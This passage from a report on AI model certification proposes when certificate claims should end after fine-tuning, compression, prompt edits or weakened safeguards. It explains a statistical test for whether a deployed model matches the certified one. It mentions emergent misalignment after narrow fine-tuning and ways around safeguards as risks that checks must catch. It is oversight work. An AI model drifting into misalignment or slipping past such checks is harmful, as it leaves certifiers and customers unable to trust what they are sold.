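For example, a company whose software finds signs of stroke in brain scans might want to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. Under the plan, the company can release the new version without another application, but only if it passes the agreed tests. A change the plan doesn't cover, such as using the software to look for tumours, would normally need a new application.

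The FDA's approach would suit routine changes to a frontier model. It would suit new training much less well, because a frontier model, unlike a stroke detector, has thousands of uses and may gain abilities that its developer didn't predict. The emergent misalignment results are a particular reason not to approve fine-tuning in advance just because its subject is narrow. A developer could plan the tests for a new version, but the certifier should see the results before extending the certificate to that version.

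A reasonable set of rules for the four example claims might be:

| Change | What should happen to the certificate |
|---|---|
| New pretraining run | All of it ends for the new model |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | The behaviour claim ends until the certifier has tested the new version; the identity claim needs a new reference copy |
| Compression of the weights to save computing power | The behaviour claim continues only if the new version passes tests agreed in advance |
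| Minor edit to the system prompt | It continues if automatic tests find no significant change |
| Tool that gives the model new abilities | The behaviour claim doesn't cover use with that tool until the certifier has tested it |
| Weaker safeguard | The behaviour claim ends immediately, unless the certifier tested the model without that safeguard |
| Serious incident or new way around the safeguards | The certifier suspends the affected claims and investigates |
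| Weaker safety framework or new approval process | The process claim covers only the period before the change |

The training claim lasts longest because later events can't change what the developer filtered out before pretraining, but it can become much less useful. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on hazardous biology, a certificate for the original filter would still be true, but it would badly mislead a customer who thought it described the current model.

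These rules also depend on the certifier finding out about changes. A developer should have to report changes before release, and its certificate should end automatically if the developer doesn't. The certifier needs a way to detect unreported changes.

### Checking that it is the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical check that needs only a model's answers. It is the most practical published method for testing the identity claim when customers can't see the weights.

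Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that the model has changed. The certifier has to compare many answers:

1. During certification, it sends the model a set of prompts several times each and keeps the answers.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts with the same settings to the product on sale.
3. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
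4. It calculates how much more the answers resemble others from their own set than answers from the other set.

The difference between the two sets is:

D = (average similarity within the tested set) + (average similarity within the deployed set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two answers from the tested model match at 40% of positions on average, two from the deployed model match at 44%, and an answer from one model matches an answer from the other at 30%. D is then 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.30, or 0.24. If the models are the same, all three averages should be about equal, and D should be close to zero.

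To find out whether 0.24 could be due to chance, the certifier mixes all the answers for each prompt, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the certifier concludes that the models differ. With this threshold, about 5% of tests on an unchanged model will raise a false alarm.

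In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-generated.) It detected slight reductions in numerical precision much less often. It detected every substitution of one model for another except within Meta's Llama family, where the success rate for some pairs was about 75%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

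Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the original more than a different model would have. Each test cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. He disclosed the connection, and the company didn't see the results before publication.

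A difference doesn't prove that a service is less safe. The provider may have compressed the model or added a watermark, and the certifier would have to investigate the cause. A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers of AI model access and cautions against treating a pass as certification of faithful service, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

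The choice of prompts therefore matters. Gao and colleagues found more differences with coding tasks and general instructions than with Wikipedia passages. For the example behaviour claim, the certifier should include biology questions that the safeguards ought to block, or it could miss a change that affects only those answers. It should also use ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't give the certifier the tested model and everyone else a different one.

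Regular testing makes a small change harder to hide. If one test has a 50% chance of detecting it, five independent tests have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest developer has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests. A failed test should therefore lead to a direct comparison of the weight files on the developer's servers rather than the immediate loss of the certificate.
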